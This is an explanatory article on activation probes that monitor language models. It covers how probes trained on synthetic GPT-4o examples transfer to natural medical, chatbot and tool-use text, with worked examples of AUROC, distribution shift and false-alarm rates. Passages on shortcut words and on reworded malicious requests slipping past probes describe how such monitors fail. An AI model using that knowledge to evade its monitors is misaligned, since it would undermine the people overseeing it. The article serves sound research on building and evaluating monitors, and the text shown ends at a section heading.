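# How probes trained on synthetic examples transfer to real medical, chatbot and tool-use inputs

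## Probes, synthetic examples and the problem of transfer

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to score a text for some property, such as whether the conversation concerns a situation where someone could be seriously harmed. Training changes only the probe, not the language model. Companies that run chatbots and software agents have begun to use probes as monitors because the model is already processing the text, so a probe adds almost no computation.

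A probe learns from labelled examples, but few exist for the properties most worth monitoring. Developers therefore usually ask another language model to write the examples, then apply the probe to quite different text, such as clinical notes, chatbot conversations and records of software agents calling tools. The problem of transfer is whether a probe trained on the synthetic examples still works on this other text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) ran the central experiment on this question, reported in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

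### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment to a token's list, drawing on the tokens that came before it, and adds the adjustment to a running total called the residual stream. A token's activation at a given layer is the running total at that point, a vector of fixed length.

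McKenzie and colleagues probed Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model with 80 layers. Each layer produces an activation of 8,192 numbers for every token, so a 100-token message produces 819,200 numbers per layer. Because every layer mixes in information from the surrounding text, the activation for "discharge" in a hospital letter differs from the activation for the same word in an electrician's manual, and a probe can use such differences.

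### The linear probe

The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the activation, w is the weight vector, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is the sigmoid function. For Llama-3.3-70B, w and b together have 8,193 parameters, compared with 70 billion in the model.

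As a toy example with activations of only two numbers, let w = (2, −1) and b = −1. One user asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach, and the activation is (1.5, 0.5). The weighted sum is 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.82. Another user asks for a soup recipe, and the activation is (0.5, 1.0). The sum is now −1 and the score is 0.27. On a graph, the probe is a straight line with scores above 0.5 on one side and below 0.5 on the other.

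Training finds the line by adjusting w and b to minimise the total penalty over all the examples. The penalty is −ln(score) for each positive example and −ln(1 − score) for each negative one, which gives 0.20 for the bleach question and 0.31 for the recipe. This is logistic regression, which *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes as the baseline approach to activation monitoring. To use the probe as a monitor, the developer must also choose a pooling rule that reduces a text's many tokens to one score, and a threshold above which the system acts.

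### From diagnostic instrument to monitor

Probes began as a way of studying neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to each of many layers of image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers because the probes measure a network without affecting it. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw image to 31% after the last block of layers. The network was gradually rearranging its information so that a linear classifier could better separate the categories. Alain and Bengio trained and tested their probes on pictures from the same collection, so their results do not show whether probes transfer to other kinds of input.

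The problem of transfer arises as soon as a probe has to monitor live traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind has put probes for cyberattack requests into user-facing versions of its Gemini model. In the same month, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a production-grade filter with a linear probe as its first stage. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying probes on Claude's internal activity to flag possible misuse in real time.

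### What a probe costs, and the two alternatives

Probes are attractive largely because they add little computation. A model already computes its activations when it answers a user, so a monitor that uses them adds only its own arithmetic. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that running Llama-3.3-70B takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, compared with 8,192 for a probe that averages over tokens.

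The two main alternatives to probes run a language model over the text a second time. A prompted classifier is a language model that receives the text and a plain-language question, such as whether the situation is high-stakes. The developer can take the written reply as the verdict, as Kramár and colleagues do, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible answers, as McKenzie and colleagues do. This method needs no training examples, but its accuracy can depend heavily on the wording of the question. To make a fine-tuned classifier, the developer replaces the model's final, word-predicting layer with a classifying one and trains the whole network further on labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues trained theirs on the same synthetic examples as their probes, so these classifiers faced the same problem of transfer.

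Either alternative can be expensive at the scale of a public chatbot. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) estimate that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to running costs. They assume 0.1% for a probe, but only as an illustration, because the true figure depends on confidential details of the model.

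The saving is smaller when a probe cannot reuse activations from the model already running. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built a personal-data detector for Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, and ran a separate, smaller model alongside the main one to obtain activations. Even so, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) puts the cost at 1/10 to 1/500 that of prompted classifiers with comparable accuracy.

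### Why the training examples are usually synthetic

Training data for monitoring probes are "almost always synthetic", according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), because labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts that developers most want to monitor. The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) flagged only 0.05% of production traffic in a trial, and some of those flags may have been false alarms. Someone collecting real attempts to obtain instructions for a biological weapon would therefore have to search a very large number of harmless conversations to find a handful. Cunningham and colleagues instead had Claude models write about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and trained on those.

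Privacy can rule out training on real examples even when they are plentiful. Rakuten's users often mention names, addresses and telephone numbers, but training on those messages would have meant using the information the probe was supposed to protect. Goodfire had no access to production data during development, so it could not know in advance how that data would differ from the synthetic set.

In other cases, public text exists but nobody has labelled it for the property in question. A collection of medical reports, for example, may be sorted by specialty with no indication of how much is at stake in each. Synthetic data avoid this problem because a developer can ask a model for a high-stakes message and label the result high-stakes. However, the generated text is only as varied as the requests and the writing model make it, and the probe will fit whatever regularities the text contains.

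### Two measures of performance

Studies of probes mostly report two numbers, which can differ considerably. Suppose a probe scores ten conversations, giving the five high-stakes ones 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and the five harmless ones 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The five positives and five negatives here form 25 pairs. The two highest positives each score above all five negatives, the next two above four each, and the lowest above three. The positive therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would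 give 1.

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, or TPR at 1% FPR, is the share of positives the probe catches when the threshold is set so that one negative in a hundred triggers a false alarm. Five negatives are too few to measure a 1% rate, but they can show how the choice of threshold affects the share caught. If the operator tolerates no false alarms, the threshold must be above 0.80, and the probe catches two of the five positives, or 40%. If the operator accepts one false alarm, the threshold can drop to just above 0.50, and the probe catches 80%.

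If the highest negative scored 0.97 instead of 0.80, the AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.76, and the share of positives that the probe catches without a false alarm would fall from 40% to zero. This is why Cunningham and colleagues warn that AUROC is not a reliable guide to performance at low false-alarm rates. They also consider the TPR at any single false-alarm rate too noisy, since it can depend on a few high-scoring negatives, as it does here. McKenzie and colleagues report both measures, and treat TPR at 1% FPR as an indication of how much a monitor could catch at a false-alarm rate that users would accept.

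### Three ways in which the data can shift

Distribution shift is any systematic difference between the examples a probe was trained on and those it later scores. The term covers at least three problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Most obviously, the inputs look different. McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic messages average 99 tokens and consist of a single turn. The medical reports they used to test their probes average 785 tokens, and the doctor–patient conversations span several turns and use a very different vocabulary. Suppose, in the toy example, that clinical style moves every activation by −0.6 on the first coordinate and +0.7 on the second. A note about a poisoned child then scores 0.40 instead of 0.82, and a routine note scores 0.05 instead of 0.27. The poisoning note still scores higher than the routine one, so AUROC would not fall, but a monitor with a threshold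 of 0.5 would now miss the poisoning. A shift that moved urgent and routine notes in different directions could also change their order.

Positives can also be rarer in real traffic than in test sets. Half of the examples in each of McKenzie and colleagues' test sets are high-stakes, a much larger share than in any ordinary chatbot's traffic. In 10,000 conversations split evenly, a probe that catches 80% of positives at a 1% false positive rate raises 4,000 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only ten of the 10,000 are high-stakes, it raises eight correct alarms and about a hundred false ones, although its AUROC and TPR have not changed. Kramár and colleagues allow for this by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set their thresholds. They penalize false alarms less on hard negatives, which are harmless requests that closely resemble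 attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax took place.

Finally, the same words may need a different label in a new setting. McKenzie and colleagues give an example from tool use. A request for a stock price is usually routine, but it becomes high-stakes when the software agent that answers it supplies real-time trading information to a financial company. A probe may be able to distinguish the two cases if the input mentions the company's business. Otherwise, the tokens are the same in both settings, so the activations and the probe's score are also the same. More training examples cannot fix this. Either the input has to include the missing context, or the operator has to train a probe for that one setting.

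### The experiment of McKenzie and colleagues

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, which they define as conversations whose context indicates that the model's output could lead to significant harm. This category includes misuse, such as someone planning a crime, but also a worried patient asking a chatbot about a drug dose. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples, and the researchers trained several designs of probe on the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. They then applied the probes, without further training, to six existing datasets: medical reports (MT Samples), doctor–patient conversations (MTS Dialog), social-media posts about mental health, chatbot conversations that include harmful requests (Anthropic HH-RLHF), prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers (Aya Redteaming), and transcripts of models using software tools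 (ToolACE). GPT-4o also labelled these datasets, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. For comparison, they ran prompted and fine-tuned classifiers of various sizes on the same texts. Five of the six datasets are natural data. Language models generated ToolACE, so it tests transfer to a new format and domain more than transfer from synthetic to natural text.

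## How the synthetic training examples are written and filtered

McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, but the results relied too heavily on particular words to signal the stakes. If most high-stakes messages contain "emergency" and hardly any low-stakes ones do, a probe can reach a low penalty by tracking that word. The word is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being the concept itself. A shortcut like this can fail on natural text, where people describe real dangers without saying "emergency" and use the word about trivial things.

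GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, turned each situation into a message, and then rated the messages so that the researchers could discard unclear ones. They also removed messages whose vocabulary revealed the label. Generating the full set took about three hours, with up to 100 requests running at once.

### Pairs of situations

Each request for a pair of situations specified a domain, a user role and a type of impact. In the example that McKenzie and colleagues print, the domain is the environment, the user role is teachers and students, and the impact is permanent harm. GPT-4o had to write one high-stakes and one low-stakes situation in at most 300 words, keeping them realistic, specific and similar in length.

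In the high-stakes situation, a teacher and her class in a small coastal town find more and more dead fish and plastic on their weekly beach cleanup. They discover that a chemical plant is illegally discharging untreated waste into the sea and alert the authorities, who stop the discharge before the damage becomes irreversible. In the low-stakes situation, a science teacher at a city school has her students turn lunch waste into compost for the school garden. Participation drops, and the class revives the project with a plan to sell the vegetables at a school market.

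Both situations involve the environment, a teacher and her students, so a probe cannot separate them by checking for schools or nature, and length helps little. But pollution and composting have different vocabularies, and over thousands of pairs the more alarming subjects will tend to be in the high-stakes examples.

Checkervarty matched examples more closely in test sets for two other concepts: whether a chatbot's reply is harmful and whether it follows the user's instruction. In most of these sets, both examples in a pair share the same user message and differ only in the reply, so a probe that tracks the topic scores at chance. This method doesn't work for high-stakes pairs, because the situation determines the label.

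### From situations to messages

GPT-4o then received both situations and wrote a message for each that someone in that situation might send to a language model. The researchers specified the form, tone, language and approximate length, and asked for the two messages to be as similar as possible while still fitting their situations. GPT-4o could answer "refuse" if the request was confusing or incoherent.

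For both the chemical plant and the compost project, the researchers asked for a question in English from someone who sounded vulnerable, for example pleading or anxious. In the chemical plant message, a resident "in desperate need of help" asks how a small coastal community can gather evidence of illegal dumping before it does irreversible damage, and what immediate action to take. In the compost message, "an anxious teacher" asks how to revive students' enthusiasm for composting and what creative approaches would make it rewarding. The messages are 49 and 42 words long, and each has a "how" question followed by a "what" question.

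Giving both messages the same tone removes a likely shortcut. People in danger often sound anxious, so if only the high-stakes messages sounded anxious, a probe could learn to detect anxiety instead of stakes. The same applies to length, language and form.

The two messages still differ in vocabulary. The resident's contains "illegal", "violations" and "irreversible damage", while the teacher's contains "creative", "rewarding" and "engaging". Some of the wording closely follows the researchers' requests. The resident's "irreversible damage" rephrases the requested "permanent harm", and the teacher describes herself as anxious, which few real teachers would do. A real resident might write only that dead fish keep washing up near the plant and leave the reader to infer the danger.

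### Removing unclear messages

GPT-4o then rated each message's stakes from 1 to 10, rated its own confidence in that score from 1 to 10, and gave a short explanation. The researchers discarded messages with a stakes score from 4 to 7 or a confidence score below 8. They labelled the remaining messages low-stakes if the stakes score was 1 to 3 and high-stakes if it was 8 to 10.

One discarded message, written to be high-stakes, says that honesty must prevail and that disclosing an error matters more than hollow achievements. The message leaves out the original situation, so a reader cannot tell whether the error occurred in a drug trial or a school essay. Another discarded message, written to be low-stakes, describes journalists carefully checking claims that an organic farming scheme has helped the local economy.

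Discarding such messages makes the labels more reliable, but leaves the probe with no examples of moderately serious situations, which real users will describe. The ratings are also not an independent check, because GPT-4o rated messages it had written. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes" rather than a broader one.

### The bag-of-words filter

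To find the remaining signal words, the researchers trained a bag-of-words classifier on the messages. It ignores word order and grammar, and scores a text by multiplying each word's count by a learned weight and adding up the results. Suppose the weights are +2 for "crisis", +1 for "safety", −2 for "minor" and 0 for every other word. "A safety crisis" then scores +3 and counts as high-stakes, while "a minor safety question" scores −1 and counts as low-stakes. "This is not a crisis" scores +2, so it also counts as high-stakes. Because the classifier uses only vocabulary, its accuracy shows how well vocabulary alone predicts the label.

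The words that most strongly predicted high stakes included "safety", "trust", "risking", "crisis", "crucial" and "emergency". Those that predicted low stakes included "minor", "low", "minimal", "simple", "delightful" and "whiskers". GPT-4o more or less wrote the label into the text when it used words such as "minor" and "minimal". "Whiskers" probably reflects the subject matter, since a message about a cat is unlikely to involve high stakes.

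McKenzie and colleagues describe what they removed in two ways. In the paper, they say they deleted messages containing the most confounding words. In their summary on the forum LessWrong, they say they deleted the messages the classifier was most confident about. The two rules would often remove the same messages, but not always. A message containing "crisis" and several low-stakes words would be deleted under the first rule, but could be kept under the second if the low-stakes words made the classifier less confident.

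The bag-of-words classifier reaches 88.9% accuracy on the training data. The paper does not specify whether this was before or after the deletions. If it was after, as the phrase "our training data" suggests, most labels can still be predicted from vocabulary alone, whereas guessing would get about half right on a balanced set. The figure may be somewhat inflated if the researchers tested the classifier on the same messages they trained it on.

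Some of this predictability is unavoidable, because people describing serious situations have to mention things like injuries, crimes and debts. A set without such word cues would hardly resemble real conversation. The figure also does not mean that the probe has learned only vocabulary, since a classifier trained on word statistics does much worse than the probe on the natural test sets.

McKenzie and colleagues report no comparison between probes trained with and without the filter, so it is unclear whether the filter improves transfer. Checkervarty tried filters based on vocabulary and on the shape of the text, and found they made no difference. Those training sets contained at most 600 examples each, so the result may not hold for much larger sets.

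### What the finished set contains

The finished set has 8,000 messages on 44 topics, from pets and household chores to cybersecurity and espionage. The situations behind them involve 14 user roles and 17 types of impact, including financial loss, mass impact and too much trust in an automated system. The largest topic, science and space exploration, accounts for only 418 of the messages. Only 457, or about 6%, fall under the two health topics, although health also comes up elsewhere, such as in messages about ageing.

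McKenzie and colleagues report the following numbers for the features they set when requesting the messages:

| Feature | Number of messages |
|---|---|
| Tone | Casual 2,295; overly polite 2,033; vulnerable 1,851; angry 1,821 |
| Language | English 4,862; Hindi 1,078; German 1,052; French 1,008 |
| Form | Third-person statement 1,924; character's perspective 1,680; question 1,518; response to the situation 1,501; prompt to a language model 1,377 |
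| Length | Very short (about 20 words) 2,940; short (50) 2,359; medium (100) 1,664; long (200) 1,037 |

Two-thirds of the messages are "short" or "very short" (roughly 50 words or fewer). Only 17% are written as prompts to a language model, and another 19% are questions. Many messages are statements about a situation, such as the discarded one about the journalists, so much of the probe's training data does not look like chatbot requests.

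Several things are missing from the set altogether:

- **Conversations with several turns.** The probe never sees a case in which the stakes become clear only after a few exchanges.
- **Long documents.** Even the "long" messages are only about 200 words, much shorter than a typical medical report.
- **Tool calls.** No message includes a request from a software agent to a program, or the data that the program sends back.
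- **Psychological harm.** McKenzie and colleagues list this, along with tool use, among the domains that the synthetic set leaves out.

All of these appear in at least one of the six test datasets.

### A test within the synthetic set

McKenzie and colleagues also checked whether the probe relied on language, length, tone or form. They trained an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, on messages with one value of a feature and tested it on messages with another. For example, a probe trained only on English messages would score Hindi ones. None of the four features had a significant effect on accuracy.

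This is good evidence that the probe was not just detecting an angry tone or a long message. It is much weaker evidence that the probe transfers to natural text, because GPT-4o wrote all the messages being compared, from the same kinds of situations and with the same habits. A probe could pass the test by using a shortcut that works across the whole set. Suppose that 90% of high-stakes messages mention some kind of emergency, whatever their tone, and only 10% of low-stakes ones do. A probe that detected only such mentions would be 90% accurate on both polite and angry messages. Translation might not remove the shortcut either, if the model represents an emergency similarly in English and Hindi.

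The probe's AUROC is above 0.99 on synthetic messages held back from training but averages about 0.916 across the six external datasets, so synthetic test scores overestimate how well the probe performs on natural data.

### Shortcuts that survive the filter

To look for remaining weaknesses, McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult messages by hand. In one, someone asks whether they were extremely wrong to go through emergency exit doors to take a food delivery. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

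Nothing else in the message changed, so that one word was enough to change the decision. "Emergency" was one of the words the bag-of-words classifier had picked out, so the filter had not removed its influence. The researchers chose their messages to expose failures, so the example does not show how often a single word has this effect in ordinary traffic. Wording can also lower the score of a high-stakes message.

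In *False Sense of Security*, the probes that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained to detect malicious requests relied much more heavily on shortcuts. The researchers combined malicious requests from published collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench with harmless ones from collections such as Alpaca and Dolly. They then trained a support vector machine, another simple classifier, on the activation of the last token. It was more than 98% accurate on held-back requests from the same collections. But a classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was between 84% and 100% accurate, and usually more than 95%, so a probe could score well on these collections without detecting harmfulness.

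To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious requests with something harmless, while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the sentence patterns, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned trigger words and the typical phrasing of malicious instructions.

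These figures are probably not a fair estimate for probes trained on matched pairs. When malicious and harmless requests come from different collections, a probe may learn to separate them by any stylistic difference between the collections instead of by malicious intent. McKenzie and colleagues avoided most of these differences by having one model write both members of each pair in the same form and tone.

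Another possible explanation for the rise after rewording is that the probes label almost anything unfamiliar as harmless, including reworded text. When Wang and colleagues trained probes on one malicious collection and tested them on others, the probes missed between 57% and 100% of the malicious requests but still recognised most of the harmless ones. Rewording the original malicious requests in the same way would help separate the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues reworded only the harmless versions.

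They also report accuracy rather than AUROC, so accuracy on unfamiliar collections may be low partly because the new style pushed scores below a fixed threshold, as in the toy example of the poisoning note.

Wang and colleagues also asked the language models directly whether requests were safe, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use that understanding. However, they report this comparison only for the original collections, where probes trained on the same sources also did very well, so it does not show how the models would have judged the harmless rewrites that the probes misclassified.

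Removing shortcuts may not be enough to make a probe transfer, because a probe that depends on shortcuts can also have other problems with new text. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) summarises an earlier study by Fomin of classifiers for malicious inputs. These lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC, on a scale of 100, when tested on collections left out of their training. A second network extracted simpler components from the activations. Fomin searched these components for shortcuts specific to each collection and found that the shortcuts did not cause the loss. David and Fomin both work for Zenity, a security vendor, and are summarising Fomin's own work, but the result fits with Checkervarty's finding that filtering the training text made no difference.

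### The habits of the writing model

A list of suspicious words cannot capture everything distinctive about a model's writing. The model may also return to the same few scenarios or consistently portray a concept in one way. Researchers studied these problems in training data for ordinary text classifiers before they became an issue for probes. Checkervarty cites work by Li and colleagues (2023) and Yu and colleagues (2023), among others, on subjectivity, diversity and bias in such data. Ren and colleagues (2025) worked on matching generated text to the distribution of text on which the classifier will be used.

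How much the generation method affects a probe seems to depend on the concept. Checkervarty reports that Kirch and colleagues (2026) found the method mattered most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response rather than by its surface form. Stakes are often clear from the subject of a message, but a reply that subtly ignores an instruction can look much like one that follows it. Recurring patterns in the writing model's text may therefore harm a probe more when the concept is harder to see on the surface.

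In Checkervarty's experiments, four language models each wrote training sets for three concepts: high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction-following. When the prompt was general and did not describe the test data, more examples usually improved the probes. But when Llama-3.3-70B wrote the instruction-following examples, the probe's AUROC peaked at 0.778 with 80 examples and fell to 0.712 with 590. The probes trained on each of the other three models' instruction-following examples had a higher AUROC with 590 examples than with 80. One plausible explanation is that the larger Llama set gave the probe more opportunity to fit patterns specific to Llama's writing, although Checkervarty did not test this directly.

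No model wrote the best examples for every probe. When the prompts described the expected conversations, Llama's examples produced the best high-stakes probe of the four (AUROC 0.948) but the worst probe for harmful replies (0.857). Combining examples from several models improved the high-stakes probe, made no difference for harmful replies, and made the instruction-following probe worse. McKenzie and colleagues used only GPT-4o, so their high-stakes probe might have been better with examples from a second model.

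## How performance on natural data is measured

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six datasets that had no labels for how high the stakes were in each text. They used GPT-4o to label the texts, then discarded the unclear cases and balanced the rest. The scores they report depend on these choices as well as on the probe.

### Building the six test sets

The researchers drew a random sample of roughly 1,000 to 4,000 texts from each collection. GPT-4o rated each text's stakes and its own confidence, using the same prompt and scales as for the synthetic messages. In the prompt, the researchers asked whether the situation is high-stakes and told the model to use its prior knowledge, but they did not define the term. The ratings therefore reflect GPT-4o's own interpretation of "high-stakes", not the definition McKenzie and colleagues give their readers.

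The researchers applied the same stakes cut-offs as before, discarding texts rated from 4 to 7, and also removed texts that GPT-4o was unsure about. They give the minimum confidence as 8 in one passage and 6 in another. They then dropped examples from the larger group, whether high-stakes or low-stakes, until the two were about equal in size. Suppose GPT-4o had rated 2,000 medical reports, with 700 at 8 or above, 400 at 3 or below, and 900 in between. The finished set would contain 400 high-stakes and 400 low-stakes reports.

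| Dataset | Contents | Type | Development examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Chatbot conversations involving harmful requests | Natural | 1,028 | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | Natural | None | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Transcripts of models using software tools | Synthetic | 328 | 734 |
| MT Samples | Doctors' transcribed reports | Natural | 278 | 604 |
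| Mental Health | Social-media posts | Natural | None | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Doctor–patient conversations | Natural | 274 | 86 |

ToolACE, the only tool-use dataset, is synthetic, so none of these results show how the probes perform on records from real software agents.

The six datasets also differ greatly in size, but an average over them gives the 86 doctor–patient conversations in MTS Dialog as much weight as the 2,984 chatbot conversations. MTS Dialog is so small because the researchers kept its original split, using the test portion for testing and the rest for development.

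### Development sets and held-out sets

Four of the six datasets have a development split, a separate set of labelled examples that the researchers used while designing their monitors. They compared probe designs on these splits and chose the attention probe because it had the highest average AUROC, above 0.95. They also tried four wordings of the question for each prompted classifier and kept the one that did best on the development data. Each dataset's development and test examples don't overlap, but they come from the same collection, so results on these four datasets show how a probe performs on a type of text its designers had already seen.

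Mental Health and Aya Redteaming had no development split and were not used in these decisions, so they are the stricter test. The probe did worse than almost every classifier on Mental Health and better than most on Aya Redteaming.

The choice of probe design probably did not inflate the results much, because the leading designs scored similarly and one of them, the softmax probe, did slightly better than the attention probe on the test sets. The development data could have helped the prompted classifiers more, since the wording of the question strongly affected some of them, especially the smaller models. However, the researchers chose the wording using an earlier version of the datasets, so it was not the best wording for some models.

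### How far the test texts differ from the training texts

McKenzie and colleagues measured the distribution shift in three ways, using synthetic messages held back from training as a baseline.

| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Vocabulary divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test messages | 99 | 0.02 | 10.43 |
| Aya Redteaming | 23 | 0.82 | 14.98 |
| Mental Health | 170 | 1.81 | 13.17 |
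| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 276 | 1.77 | 6.28 |
| MTS Dialog | 328 | 2.50 | 6.03 |
| MT Samples | 785 | 1.76 | 8.25 |
| ToolACE | 804 | 2.11 | 7.05 |

Length matters because a pooling rule that works for 99 tokens may not work for 800.

The vocabulary figure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares how often each token occurs in two collections:

D = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is token t's share of the test text, q(t) is its share of the training text, and the sum runs over the 5,000 most frequent tokens. D is zero if every token has the same share of both texts. Suppose the only tokens were "tablet" and "crisis", and "tablet" made up 80% of the test text and 20% of the training text. D would then be 0.8 × ln 4 − 0.2 × ln 4, or 0.83.

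The exponential of D is the factor by which a typical test token is more common in the test text than in the training text. Assuming McKenzie and colleagues used natural logarithms, this factor is about 2.3 for Aya Redteaming, about 12 for MTS Dialog, and 1.02 for the synthetic test messages.

Some of this divergence comes from differences in language rather than subject matter. About 39% of the synthetic messages are in Hindi, German or French, whereas the HH-RLHF conversations are in English. An all-English collection would therefore have a divergence of roughly 0.5 from the training set even if its English were identical to GPT-4o's, which would account for more than a quarter of HH-RLHF's 1.77.

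Perplexity measures how badly a language model, here Llama-3.3-70B, predicts a text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually appear in the text. If the model gave each of them a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

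By this measure, four of the six test sets are more predictable to Llama than the synthetic messages. The doctor–patient conversations differ most from the training set in vocabulary, yet they have the lowest perplexity. Text can therefore be very different from a probe's training examples without being unusual for the language model. The comparison is not quite even, because longer texts give the model more context to predict from, and Aya's 23-token prompts give it very little.

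None of these statistics predicts well how a probe will transfer. HH-RLHF's vocabulary divergence is more than twice Aya's, and its average text is twelve times as long, but the probe has a higher AUROC on HH-RLHF (0.95) than on Aya (0.90).

### Average results and the prompted classifiers

On the synthetic test messages, the probe's AUROC is above 0.99, which means it scores the low-stakes text above the high-stakes one in fewer than 10 of every 1,000 pairs. Across the six external datasets, its average AUROC is 0.916, or 84 such errors per 1,000 pairs. That is at least eight times the error rate on the synthetic messages, but still far better than chance.

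Checkervarty estimated how well a probe could do on these datasets with ideal training data, which helps interpret the shortfall. He used a probe on Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model from Google, and the four datasets that have development splits. He divided each test set into five parts, trained on four, scored the fifth, and repeated this until he had scored every part. The average AUROC was 0.981. The activations therefore contain almost everything needed to reproduce GPT-4o's labels, and most of the loss seems to come from training on the wrong kind of text. The comparison with 0.916 is only approximate, because Checkervarty used another model and left out the two held-out sets.

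Prompting Llama-3.3-70B works slightly better than probing it. In a comparison across model sizes, McKenzie and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.929 for the prompted model, which means it ranks 71 of every 1,000 pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe does slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.887 against 0.877 for the prompted model.

However, the paper has a second set of figures for what appear to be the same prompted classifiers on the same six datasets. These are in a table about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In that table, Llama-3.3-70B with ordinary prompting has an AUROC of 0.970, and Llama-3.1-8B has 0.916. Prompting the 70B model makes about 15% fewer ordering errors than the probe if its AUROC is 0.929, as in the first set, but 64% fewer if it is 0.970. For the 8B model, the second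 figure would put prompting ahead of the probe.

McKenzie and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The first set is probably better to use, because they compare it directly with the probe results. It also fits their statement that the 70B model's probes outperform the prompted 8B model, whereas 0.916 would make them tie.

The chain-of-thought results still show the effect of reasoning before answering, because that comparison stays within one table. Reasoning raised Gemma-3-12B's score from 0.908 to 0.959 but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.970 to 0.928. The smallest Llama model failed to give a valid answer 77% of the time. Writing out the reasoning also takes time, so McKenzie and colleagues consider the method impractical for real-time monitoring.

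At a 1% false positive rate, the gap between the two approaches is wider. The best probe catches 43% of high-stakes texts, and the best language-model classifier catches 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone in a system where each false alarm affects a user. They suggest using the probe as a first filter, with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, and sending whatever it flags for further analysis.

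The figures at a 1% false-alarm rate are also less certain than the AUROC figures, because that rate allows about 15 false alarms on HH-RLHF but only three on MT Samples. On MTS Dialog, which has 43 low-stakes conversations, a single false alarm gives a rate of 2.3%.

### False alarms when high-stakes conversations are rare

Balancing the test sets does not bias AUROC or the two error rates, but it hides how many of a monitor's alarms would be false in ordinary use. The following table applies the best probe's 43% detection rate and 1% false positive rate to a million conversations:

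| Share that are high-stakes | High-stakes conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test sets | 215,000 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 1% | 4,300 | 9,900 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 430 | 9,990 | 4% |

If 1% of a million conversations are high-stakes, the probe catches 43% of the 10,000 high-stakes conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the 990,000 harmless ones.

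Switching to the best language-model classifier would help only slightly: if 1% of conversations were high-stakes, it would catch 5,500 of them instead of 4,300, and 36% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms matters more. If only 0.1% of conversations were high-stakes, a probe that caught 43% of them would need a false positive rate of about 0.04% for half of its alarms to be correct. The six test sets contain roughly 3,200 low-stakes texts, so at that rate only about one would trigger an alarm, which is too few to show whether a probe meets this standard.

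By the same arithmetic, the proposed first filter, with a false positive rate of 20%, would pass about 198,000 harmless conversations to the next stage out of every million it screens. A small language model may be able to review that many, but a person could not.

### Choosing a threshold without real data

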